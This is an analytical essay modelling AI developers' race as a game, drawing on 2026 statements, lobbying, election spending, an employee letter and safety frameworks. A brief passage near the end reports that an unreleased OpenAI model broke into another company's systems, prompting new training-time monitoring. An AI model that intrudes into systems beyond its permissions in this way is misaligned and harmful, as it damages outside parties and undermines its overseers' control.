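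A claim by Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, comes closer to the model's p. When he joined OpenAI's board and safety committee in September 2026, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it". His claim would apply to a lone developer as well as to two racing ones. Anyone who agreed would have a strong reason to rank R above T until alignment improved, whatever they thought of their rivals. But the claim gives a lone developer no reason to stop safety research, or to permanently give up building if that research succeeds.

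### What a leader stands to win and lose

W and D measure what the outcomes are worth to whoever decides, and people could reasonably value them very differently. A company that counted only its shareholders' money could lose no more than it was worth. Nolan reports that Anthropic's stock market listing could value it at close to $2 trillion. If a company worth $2 trillion stood to gain another $2 trillion by building alone, W and |D| would be equal and the threshold would be 50%. At a 25% risk, building alone would have an expected gain of $1 trillion. A chief executive who counted the deaths of everyone on Earth would consider building alone much worse at the same risk.

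But a chief executive may expect to gain far more than money. Someone who thinks AI will cure the diseases that would otherwise kill them or their family may put W very high. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years earlier. He also says that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits, or leaves AI to authoritarian powers.

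If giving up those benefits is a loss, joint restraint should be worth less than 0. Suppose its payoff, R, is −10. In the worked example, the game is then a deadlock up to a risk of 13.5% and a prisoner's dilemma from there up to 18.2%. At 15%, the payoffs from building are unchanged, but building alone (−6.5) is now better than joint restraint (−10), so forgone benefits alone are enough to turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Like wolajacy's case against a pause, this argument is weaker if people can be sure the pause will end.

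Musk has talked about these stakes in unusually personal terms. After his company released Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it. A year later, asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of blowing up and killing him, he said yes. Taken literally, accepting a 20% chance means that he considers death less than four times as bad as the trip is good. His answer is a poor guide to how he values human extinction, because most people affected by AI have not chosen the risk as a rocket passenger has.

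In the same interview, Musk said that he saw no way to stop AI, and that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. A button that stopped everyone would produce joint restraint, so this remark suggests that he ranks P above R, as in deadlock. By contrast, his remark that one can be sad about AI's acceleration or "join the club" implies only that he ranks P above S. He introduced the button remark with "perhaps", and two months later he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. The two positions are compatible, since a person can prefer racing to stopping forever and still prefer a slower pace to either.

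### Thinking yourself safer than your rivals

Tan's "saviour premium" depends on a developer believing that its own AI is safer than its rivals'. TechSpot quotes Coxon as saying that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Anthropic has described its position similarly but less starkly. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, it calls building a technology it considers dangerous a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier.

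Suppose a developer sees a 5% risk if it wins and a 20% risk if its rival does. Since each is equally likely to win a race, its leader could truthfully put the risk of a race at 12.5%, an estimate that seems to imply a stag hunt. But with the prizes in the worked example, the developer's payoffs are T = 4.5, R = 0, P = −8.55 and S = −21.6, which form a prisoner's dilemma. If it instead believed that both companies' systems carried a 12.5% risk, T would fall to −3.75 and the game would be a stag hunt. Outside evaluation of both companies could therefore change the game without any penalties, if it persuaded each that it was no safer than the other.

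Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disputes a version of this account. He says Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices work and using competition to spread them, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. For example, he asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. If this works, a company at the frontier lowers the risk its rivals create as well as its own, and dropping out would make the race more dangerous. That would be a reason to rank P above S, but it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if its rivals stopped, because there would be nobody left to influence.

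Amodei also argues that the risk depends on how people build AI and that the right choices can make it very small, so he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. A leader could therefore put the world's risk at 25% and still expect a much lower risk from careful development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence, and is not clearly on track to get one, also makes it harder to assume that the company's own risk is small.

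### Whether leaders mean it

Leaders have an incentive to exaggerate the danger, because doing so makes their products sound powerful and may encourage rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or "fear marketing" a few weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, considers Amodei's January 2026 essay partly a marketing message, because Anthropic's reputation for safety helps the company win business customers, but doesn't think Amodei was insincere.

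Leaders also have reasons to play the danger down. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* describes Musk's decision to look on the bright side as one that "conveniently serves his own interests". If critics can attribute both alarm and optimism to self-interest, a motive is weak evidence that a particular statement is false. A warning is evidence of worry to the extent that worried people give such warnings more often than unworried people do.

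Suppose we initially think a leader is equally likely to privately put the risk above or below 10%. A leader who puts it above 10% has an 80% chance of saying so in public, and one who puts it below has a 40% chance of making the same claim for commercial reasons. After hearing the claim, we should be about 67% confident that the leader believes it. If unworried leaders made the claim only 10% of the time, the figure would be 89%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the principle that a warning is better evidence when giving it would hurt someone who didn't believe it.

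Coxon's warning meets that standard better than most. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up shares whose value a marketing stunt might have raised. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company too. His sacrifice is good evidence of what he believes, but much weaker evidence of what Amodei or Altman believes. Hubinger and Marks risked trouble with their employer by agreeing with him, although that risk may have been small at a company that markets itself on safety.

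Coxon also told Axios that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. The remark is relevant to what the company believes about its rivals, but not to whether its risk estimates are sincere.

Someone may also sincerely believe a risk estimate that they reached for the wrong reasons. Musk says that he declined to take part in AI for a long time, then came to feel that all roads led to acceleration, and is now more cheerful about the outcome. If joining the race made him more optimistic, his optimism can't explain why he joined. Staff who stay at AI companies might become more optimistic in the same way, and those who can't may leave, as Coxon did. The people who remain could then have lower risk estimates than the industry began with, though Marks's remark about senior employees suggests that this has not happened at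 Anthropic.

### Working backwards from the race

In the model, someone who would build AI alone at a 10% risk of catastrophe reveals only that |D| is less than 9W, which doesn't imply that they care very little about catastrophe. A person who expected AI to end most disease and poverty could accept that risk and still regard extinction as eight times as bad as success would be good. Many people would object to one person accepting the risk on everyone else's behalf, but they could do so without claiming that the person doesn't care.

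We can infer even less from the companies' actual behaviour, because none of them is building alone. If a rival is certain to race, the size of D does not affect a developer's choice, so racing is informative about D only if the developer thinks its rival might hold back. Suppose a leader puts the risk at 25% and the rival's chance of restraint at one half. With W at 10 and L at −2, racing is the better choice only if |D| is less than 48, or 4.8 times W. If a leader who races thinks catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, then either the leader does not really believe one of those two probabilities or racing is a mistake by the leader's own standards.

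TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reports that Amodei still thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. In his November 2026 essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also wanted the industry to slow down. These views are consistent if the loss from catastrophe is not too many times larger than the gain from success. If W is 10, L is −2 and D is only −10, and a race carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, then a joint race is worth 0.5 and stopping is worth 0. If a slower pace for both developers cut the risk to 10% and the delay reduced the payoff by 0.5, joint pacing would be worth 2.1.

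If "restrain" means stopping, this developer is in a deadlock, with T = 5, P = 0.5, R = 0 and S = −4. If it means slowing down, and a developer that races alone still gets 5, R rises to 2.1 and the developer is in a prisoner's dilemma. This developer would oppose a ban on superintelligence but could support a limit on the speed of development if the limit also applied to its rivals.

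## What lobbying for binding rules shows

A company that sincerely supports a rule slowing every developer, including itself, prefers joint restraint (R) to a joint race (P). Its support is evidence against deadlock but doesn't show which of the other three games the developers face.

Actual rules also have costs and side effects. A company's gain from a rule, G, is roughly

G = (R − P) + A − C,

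where A is any advantage the rule gives it over its rivals and C is the cost of complying. In the deadlock described at the start, R − P is −1. If a rule hurts the rival badly enough that A is 2, and C is 0.5, then G is 0.5 and the developer backs the rule even though it would rather race. In the prisoner's dilemma, R − P is 1, but if the rule favours the rival (A = −1) and C is again 0.5, then G is −0.5 and the developer opposes it.

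A company can also gain by backing a bill that would hurt it if passed. Suppose its backing raises the bill's chance of becoming law by h and earns it goodwill worth s. If the law would change the company's payoff by G, the company gains from backing the bill when hG + s is positive. A company that would lose 20 from the law and gain 1 in goodwill should therefore back the bill as long as its support adds less than five percentage points to the bill's chances.

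The kind of rule a company asks for is more informative. If it asks for inspections without penalties, that suggests a stag hunt, where proof of a rival's restraint is enough for a company to hold back too. A request for penalties suggests a prisoner's dilemma less clearly, because a stag hunter may also want them. With the payoffs used at the start, a stag hunter will race if it thinks its rival is 60% likely to keep racing even under inspection, and it could stop only if a penalty deterred the rival. A company that wants rules to bind mainly its rivals is seeking an advantage or fears falling behind, and neither motive shows how it ranks R against P.

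### State laws and federal pre-emption

California's SB 1047, introduced in 2024, was the first big test of developers' positions on binding rules. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic failures. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments that narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September.

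OpenAI said it opposed the bill because the federal government should regulate frontier AI, a position that a company in any of the four games could hold. The bill also did not limit the speed of development. OpenAI's opposition was therefore weak evidence of deadlock, and Anthropic's lukewarm support was weak evidence against deadlock.

The laws that passed are less demanding. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, mainly require large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic helped to pass both laws and SB 315 in Illinois. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had accepted similar European or federal commitments. It spoke in favour of the RAISE Act after the governor had signed it, while calling for a federal law.

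Disclosure might one day help developers trust each other, but it slows nobody down by much, so a company could support these laws whichever way it ranked R and P. Even the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws wanted more than the laws required. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, they urged the labs to agree on a joint framework for pacing, because they thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

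Companies have also fought over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House for it. Congress then considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, with no federal rules to replace them. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Amodei now says, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a federal law should mostly set minimum standards, which states could usually exceed.

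A request for pre-emption is hard to interpret without knowing what the company wants to replace the state laws with. A developer that wanted one strict national limit and a developer that wanted no limits could both complain about fifty different sets of rules, but only the second would be content with a moratorium that didn't replace them.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, took opposite sides on AI rules in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. Public First wants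 stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that none of the money was spent on elections.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for a New York City seat in Congress. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million, out of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all the primaries. By the November election, AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

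Leading the Future's campaign is what we would expect from donors in a deadlock, who would pay to prevent restraint. Andreessen's published view that the greatest risk of AI is Chinese dominance also suggests a deadlock. But the RAISE Act mostly requires disclosure, and a donor could oppose it because it is a state law while favouring a national or global slowdown. Brockman may be an example. In November 2026, five months after the primary, he and Sam Altman published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes. He may have changed his mind, or he may object only to limits that individual states set.

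These sums are large for a congressional primary but tiny for the companies. Anthropic's stock market listing was expected to value it at nearly $2 trillion, so even if it had paid the whole $15 million, that would have been less than a thousandth of 1% of its expected value. A company could spend that much to improve its reputation, or to guard against a law it thought unlikely. So the spending shows which side the donors were on, but not how much restraint they would accept.

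### What the employees asked for

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks only that Washington back work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools" that pacing would require. This is more specific than asking for safety rules, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

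On 28 July, the day it appeared, the letter had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* compares a count from that evening with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Musk's SpaceX, which includes xAI, was conspicuously missing.

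Senior people signed at a much higher rate than the staff as a whole. They included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Meta's leadership was less united. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values".

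Wanting the option of a pause is weaker evidence than wanting a pause, because even a developer in a deadlock could want the option. Take the payoffs from the worked example on risk, where joint restraint beats a joint race only if the risk of catastrophe is above about 3.8%. Suppose a developer sees a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 15%. Its overall estimate is 2.4%, so it would rather race today. But if it later learned that the risk was 15%, joint restraint would be better than a joint race by 11.6. A tool that made a pause possible in that case would be worth about 1.2 to it now.

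OpenAI's endorsement fits this pattern. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. That places R above P under those conditions, but OpenAI did not say they had arrived.

Critics asked why the companies needed Washington. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. But a company that stopped alone would get S, and the letter is about making R possible. Refusing to stop alone while asking for a way to stop together is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. It would be odd only in chicken, where a developer does better to stop if its rival won't.

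The letter calls for both technical and governance tools, so it doesn't favor either assurance or enforcement. Nolan reports that, according to experts, the labs want a neutral body to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Verification and shared rules would work in a prisoner's dilemma, and would also reassure developers in a stag hunt who worry that others won't slow down.

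### Amodei's five principles

Amodei went further in November 2026 with an outline for federal legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a two-part commentary on the essay, says that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block both releases and internal training runs.
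- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as bank examiners do.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- An agency would block the training or deployment of models that crossed capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

In June, Amodei had asked for mandatory testing and the power to block deployment. Extending that power to training matters because a company barred only from releasing a model could keep racing to build more capable ones internally. Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research, but now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

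The waiting period is meant to stop AI from speeding up its own development too quickly, but its effect could be modest. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster than the previous one. During a 75-day wait, the company would do work it could have done in 62.5 days with the new model, so it would lose 12.5 days. A bigger jump in capability would increase the loss. The power to stop training could slow a company much more.

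Anthropic adopted its own wait of only 14 days, which in the same example would cost it a little over two. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reads the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. The difference is also evidence about payoffs, because Anthropic says it would accept a long wait if the law imposed one on everybody, but it has chosen not to accept one alone. Taken at face value, this ranks R above P, and P above S, for a wait of 60 to 90 days. Those rankings fit a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt and count against both deadlock and chicken.

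It is still unclear whether Anthropic would wait that long if its rivals did so voluntarily, which depends on how T compares with R. Amodei's request for legal force is some evidence that he does not expect everyone to comply without it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as writing, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." But he could be worried about his rivals' temptation to cheat, Anthropic's, or both.

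Other companies were vaguer that week. Altman and Brockman proposed that labs prove their safeguards before crossing each new limit on capability, but Parekh points out that they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. A company in a stag hunt might propose this, since it would need only proof that the others were cooperating, but so might a company that wanted credit for caution without being bound. Demis Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation". In those statements, neither said how much anyone would have to slow down.

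| Company | On SB 1047 in 2024 | In the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave qualified support | Wants binding rules and a power to stop training |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wants shared limits but names no enforcer |
| Google | Opposed | Hassabis backs a global pact on human control |
| Meta | Opposed | Chief scientist signs the letter, Zuckerberg attacks tight control |
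| xAI | Musk supported it | Conspicuously absent from the letter |

### Baptists, bootleggers and rivals' costs

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a measure, such as a regulation, that raises its own costs if it hurts competitors more. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a company's cost per unit and $3 to its rival's, and the market price rises by $2. The company now makes $1 more on each unit, so its total profit rises unless it loses too many sales.

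Bruce Yandle named this kind of politics the same year in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists support laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support the same laws because they shut the legal competition for a day. The Baptists supply a reason that politicians can repeat in public, and the bootleggers have the money. An AI company that fears catastrophe and also wants fewer competitors would be both a Baptist and a bootlegger.

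David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules meant to govern it. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that testing and audits are fixed costs that only large labs can absorb. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $50 billion, and half the revenue of one that earned $100 million. If the small company then closed and its customers brought the large one more than $50 million in extra profit, the large company would come out ahead under the rule.

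Most small developers would escape these costs because the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier. But Sacks's point still applies to a start-up trying to reach the frontier, which would have to pay for compliance before it had an established lab's revenue. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. If legislators extended the rules to smaller models, the plan would be safer by those advocates' standards but closer to what Sacks fears.

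In September, Sacks had made a different charge. He told the labs that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence, and should stop asking for antitrust law to be suspended "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). This charge implies that the labs want joint restraint, because restraint is profitable for members of a cartel. The other charge does not imply this, since a company that wants to shut out competitors may not want to slow down itself.

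For example, suppose two labs each earn $10 billion a year and each spend $6 billion on the race, leaving $4 billion. If both halved their spending and kept their customers, each would have $7 billion. If only one did, it might lose enough business to be left with $3 billion while the other made $8 billion. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma even if neither lab fears catastrophe. If Sacks is right about the cartel, the labs do prefer R to P, and the dispute is over whether their reasons are good for anyone else.

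Some critics who want strong regulation have similar doubts. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but he also doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but argues that his September proposals all benefited Anthropic, which was winning the race and already used many of the practices it wanted to make compulsory. Karpf also objects that bank examiners work only because governments require them. Writing the evaluators into law, as the November plan does, answers that objection, but Anthropic would still have a head start in working with them.

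### Telling restraint from advantage

Companies that want restraint and companies that want an advantage over rivals may support the same rules, but only the former should accept rules that burden them more than their rivals. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Requiring evaluators burdens it relatively little because it already has them. A waiting period would probably burden the leader most, at least if it worked like Anthropic's own, which applies to a model that advances the frontier. A follower that was catching up could then use its new model immediately.

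Amodei's position on liability also counts against the charge of capture. Sacks accused the labs of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that regulation should add to existing liability rules. A company seeking only protection would likely ask for compliance to shield it from liability.

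But Anthropic also supports rules that would fall almost entirely on others. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. The software developer Willison notes that Amodei has also called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations", which train models on the outputs of other developers' models, while saying that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weights models (models that anyone can download and run). Export controls and a crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's lead whether or not anybody slowed down. They could also make a slowdown safer by keeping others from catching up during it, so they fit both explanations.

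Another test is whether a company's stance on regulation stays the same when its rank in the race changes. The leader benefits from a rule that freezes the order, while its rivals benefit from one that holds the leader back. Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in May 2023, when OpenAI was clearly ahead. The company opposed SB 1047 a year later, and by November 2026, when Karpf and others thought Anthropic had overtaken it, Altman was calling for shared limits. OpenAI has therefore called for limits both when it led and when it was thought to have fallen behind, although SB 1047, which it opposed, would have required more of developers than the state laws that passed later.

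Anthropic supported some regulation when it trailed OpenAI and asked for much more once it led, as the capture theory predicts. Amodei explains the change in *Policy on the AI Exponential* by saying that nobody knew enough about the risks in 2023 and 2024 to write good rules, and that newer models have made the risks plain. Anthropic's lead and the evidence of danger grew over the same period, so its record so far fits both explanations. If Anthropic fell behind and still wanted the government to be able to stop its training runs, the capture theory would be much harder to believe.

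It would also help to compare what companies say in public with what they ask for in private. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not which side it took. Letters to legislators and proposed amendments are better evidence. In September 2026, just after Altman endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that those talks would let the industry police itself. A company that wanted joint restraint would have had reason to push for a stronger bill, though OpenAI may have thought only a weak one could pass.

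A better opportunity for this comparison may come soon. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing broad AI legislation for January 2027, when their party takes control of both houses, although any bill would still need the president's signature. If a binding speed limit came close to passing, companies that supported it would risk being bound by it. Those that had wanted only the goodwill would then have reason to ask for delays, exemptions and weaker penalties, and their proposed amendments would show which parts of the limit they wanted to avoid.

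## How developers act when a rival moves ahead

Every few months, one developer launches a better model, and how the others respond is evidence about how they rank a joint race (P) against restraining alone (S). A company that speeds up after a rival's launch looks more like a player in a stag hunt than one in a prisoner's dilemma, because in the two-choice game a prisoner's dilemma player would already have been going at full speed.

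### When speed comes in degrees

Real companies choose among many speeds, which makes the test less clear. Suppose a developer picks a speed x between 0 (a complete stop) and 1 (full speed), and its payoff is mx − 5x². Here m is the value of speed and 5x² is the downside of haste, which includes expense, mistakes and danger. The best speed is m/10, because going any faster adds more downside than value. If the developer could choose only between full speed and a stop, it would choose full speed whenever m was above 5.

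In the table, m depends on what the rival does.

| Developer's preferences | m if rival stops | m if rival races | Best speed if rival stops | Best speed if rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock | 6 | 8 | 60% | 80% |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 6 | 40% | 60% |
| Harmony | 2 | 4 | 20% | 40% |
| Chicken | 6 | 4 | 60% | 40% |
| Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock | 8 | 6 | 80% | 60% |

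The first three developers each speed up by 20 percentage points when their rival starts to race. Yet the developer in the harmony row would rather stop than go at full speed, whatever its rival does. The slope of a developer's response shows how its gain from advancing changes with the rival's conduct (δ in the market-entry models), but not whether that gain is ever negative.

Slowing down is also ambiguous, because the developers in the last two rows both slow by 20 points but only one has chicken preferences. So speeding up in response to a rival's speed is evidence against chicken, but slowing down doesn't prove it. A developer's speed would be more informative than its change in speed, since in this example a developer prefers full speed to a stop exactly when its best speed is above 50%. But outsiders rarely know how fast a company could go if it tried.

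A launch also differs from a change of speed because it shows who is ahead. A company that finds itself behind may hurry to catch up or, like Cockburn's runner 20 metres back, decide that it can't. A launch can also reveal that customers want a product or that a technique works, which would make speed more valuable to rivals even if the company behind the launch never built anything again.

### What companies changed after a launch

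OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within about three weeks, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper described Google's internal plans to accept more risk when releasing AI products and to review them faster. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. It merged its two main AI research groups in April.

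When ChatGPT came out, Google already had a similar system, LaMDA, which it had shown in 2021 but kept from general release, partly because wrong answers could damage its reputation. Google held back while its rivals had nothing comparable on the market and advanced once one of them did. If "advance" means releasing a chatbot, this looks like a stag hunt, because a prisoner's dilemma player would have released LaMDA first. But a company that had always wanted to advance alone would have behaved the same way if it had underestimated how much it stood to gain. Google did not know in 2021 how popular a chatbot would be, and ChatGPT showed that there was a large market and that Google's search business might be in danger.

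Reports about OpenAI's safety tests concern competition in general more than any one launch. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, when it had a clear lead. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the main safety tests for a later model, GPT-4o, into about a week to meet a launch date in May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers now had days instead of months, and attributed the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and said in 2025 that automation had made its tests more efficient.

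OpenAI had given a similar explanation in its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models without as much training, so it needed automated tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment". It also expected to reuse many safeguards from one model to the next. Some of the shortening could therefore have happened without rivals. Even if competition explains all of it, a company that cuts tests from six months to a week has shown that it will give up some caution for speed, but it hasn't shown that it would rather race than stop, and neither has the developer in the harmony row.

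Google's Gemini 3, released on 18 November 2025, prompted a code red at OpenAI. In early December Sam Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to postpone other work, including advertising and agents for shopping and health. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, although its executives said the model had been in development for months. The code red clearly shifted people and attention to ChatGPT. OpenAI's willingness to delay advertising work for this suggests that it puts a high value on not falling behind, but moving staff to the main product does not necessarily make AI more dangerous.

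On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. If three companies each launched six important models a year on random dates, two different companies would launch within three days of each other about twice a year, but on the same day only about once every three years. A cluster of launches in one week is therefore weak evidence that companies are reacting to each other, but two launches in the same hour are much stronger evidence.

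Even so, the companies probably reacted by timing their announcements. A company can hold a finished model for a day, or bring a launch forward by a week, without changing how fast it develops the next one. Companies can time their warnings the same way. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that Altman called for limits on superintelligence hours after Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model.

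A statistical study of release dates would have to separate reactions to rivals from chance, marketing and common causes such as new chips. Launch dates alone would be a poor measure of speed. It would be better to look at how long each company tested each model, when it started training, and how much computing power it took away from safety work, and to compare these with how close its nearest rival was at the time. It would also help to know what a company did when its lead grew. If tests became shorter as rivals caught up and longer as they fell back, we could be fairly confident that the company was responding to its rivals, though we would have measured only how strongly it responded.

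### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies say how they might respond to a less careful rival. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, and stricter ones during development if the model reaches "Critical". If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released such a system without comparable safeguards, it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". Any such change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay "more protective than the other AI developer".

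Suppose a developer gains 2 from dropping a safeguard, because it can move faster, and would lose 100 from a major attack. If every other model is protected, dropping the safeguard adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an attack, so the developer loses 8 overall. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, dropping the safeguard adds only one point, so the developer gains 1 overall. It therefore keeps its safeguard if its rivals keep theirs and drops it if they don't, as in a stag hunt.

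Under its third condition, OpenAI would keep its safeguards stronger than a careless rival's, even if it lowered them in response. But the standard depends on the least careful company. If nine developers kept strong safeguards and a tenth released an equally capable model with almost none, OpenAI could lower its own to just above the tenth company's, as long as the added risk was small. The clause also doesn't commit OpenAI to restoring its safeguards if the tenth company improves.

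OpenAI put the clause more briefly when it announced the framework in April 2025, writing that if a rival released a high-risk system, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line at the time. A less noticed passage in the framework lets rivals affect OpenAI's decisions even when none of the three conditions is met. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already create. A careless rival could therefore make an ordinary approval easier without OpenAI announcing any change in its standards.

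The clause is about safeguards, but it could also affect speed. For a model with Critical capability, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The clause also covers Critical systems, so a rival's unprotected Critical model could in principle lower the standard OpenAI must meet before resuming. This is the closest the framework comes to ranking P above S.

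Safeguards can also use enough computing power to affect a race. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into another company's systems, OpenAI began to require new monitoring while it trained its most capable models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing power at roughly 20%. A competitor that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power for training. OpenAI's decision shows that it will sometimes accept a burden that its rivals may not share.

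The clause may not last, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. In May, the company had said that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it was still using the framework to classify Astra as its first model with Critical cybersecurity capability.

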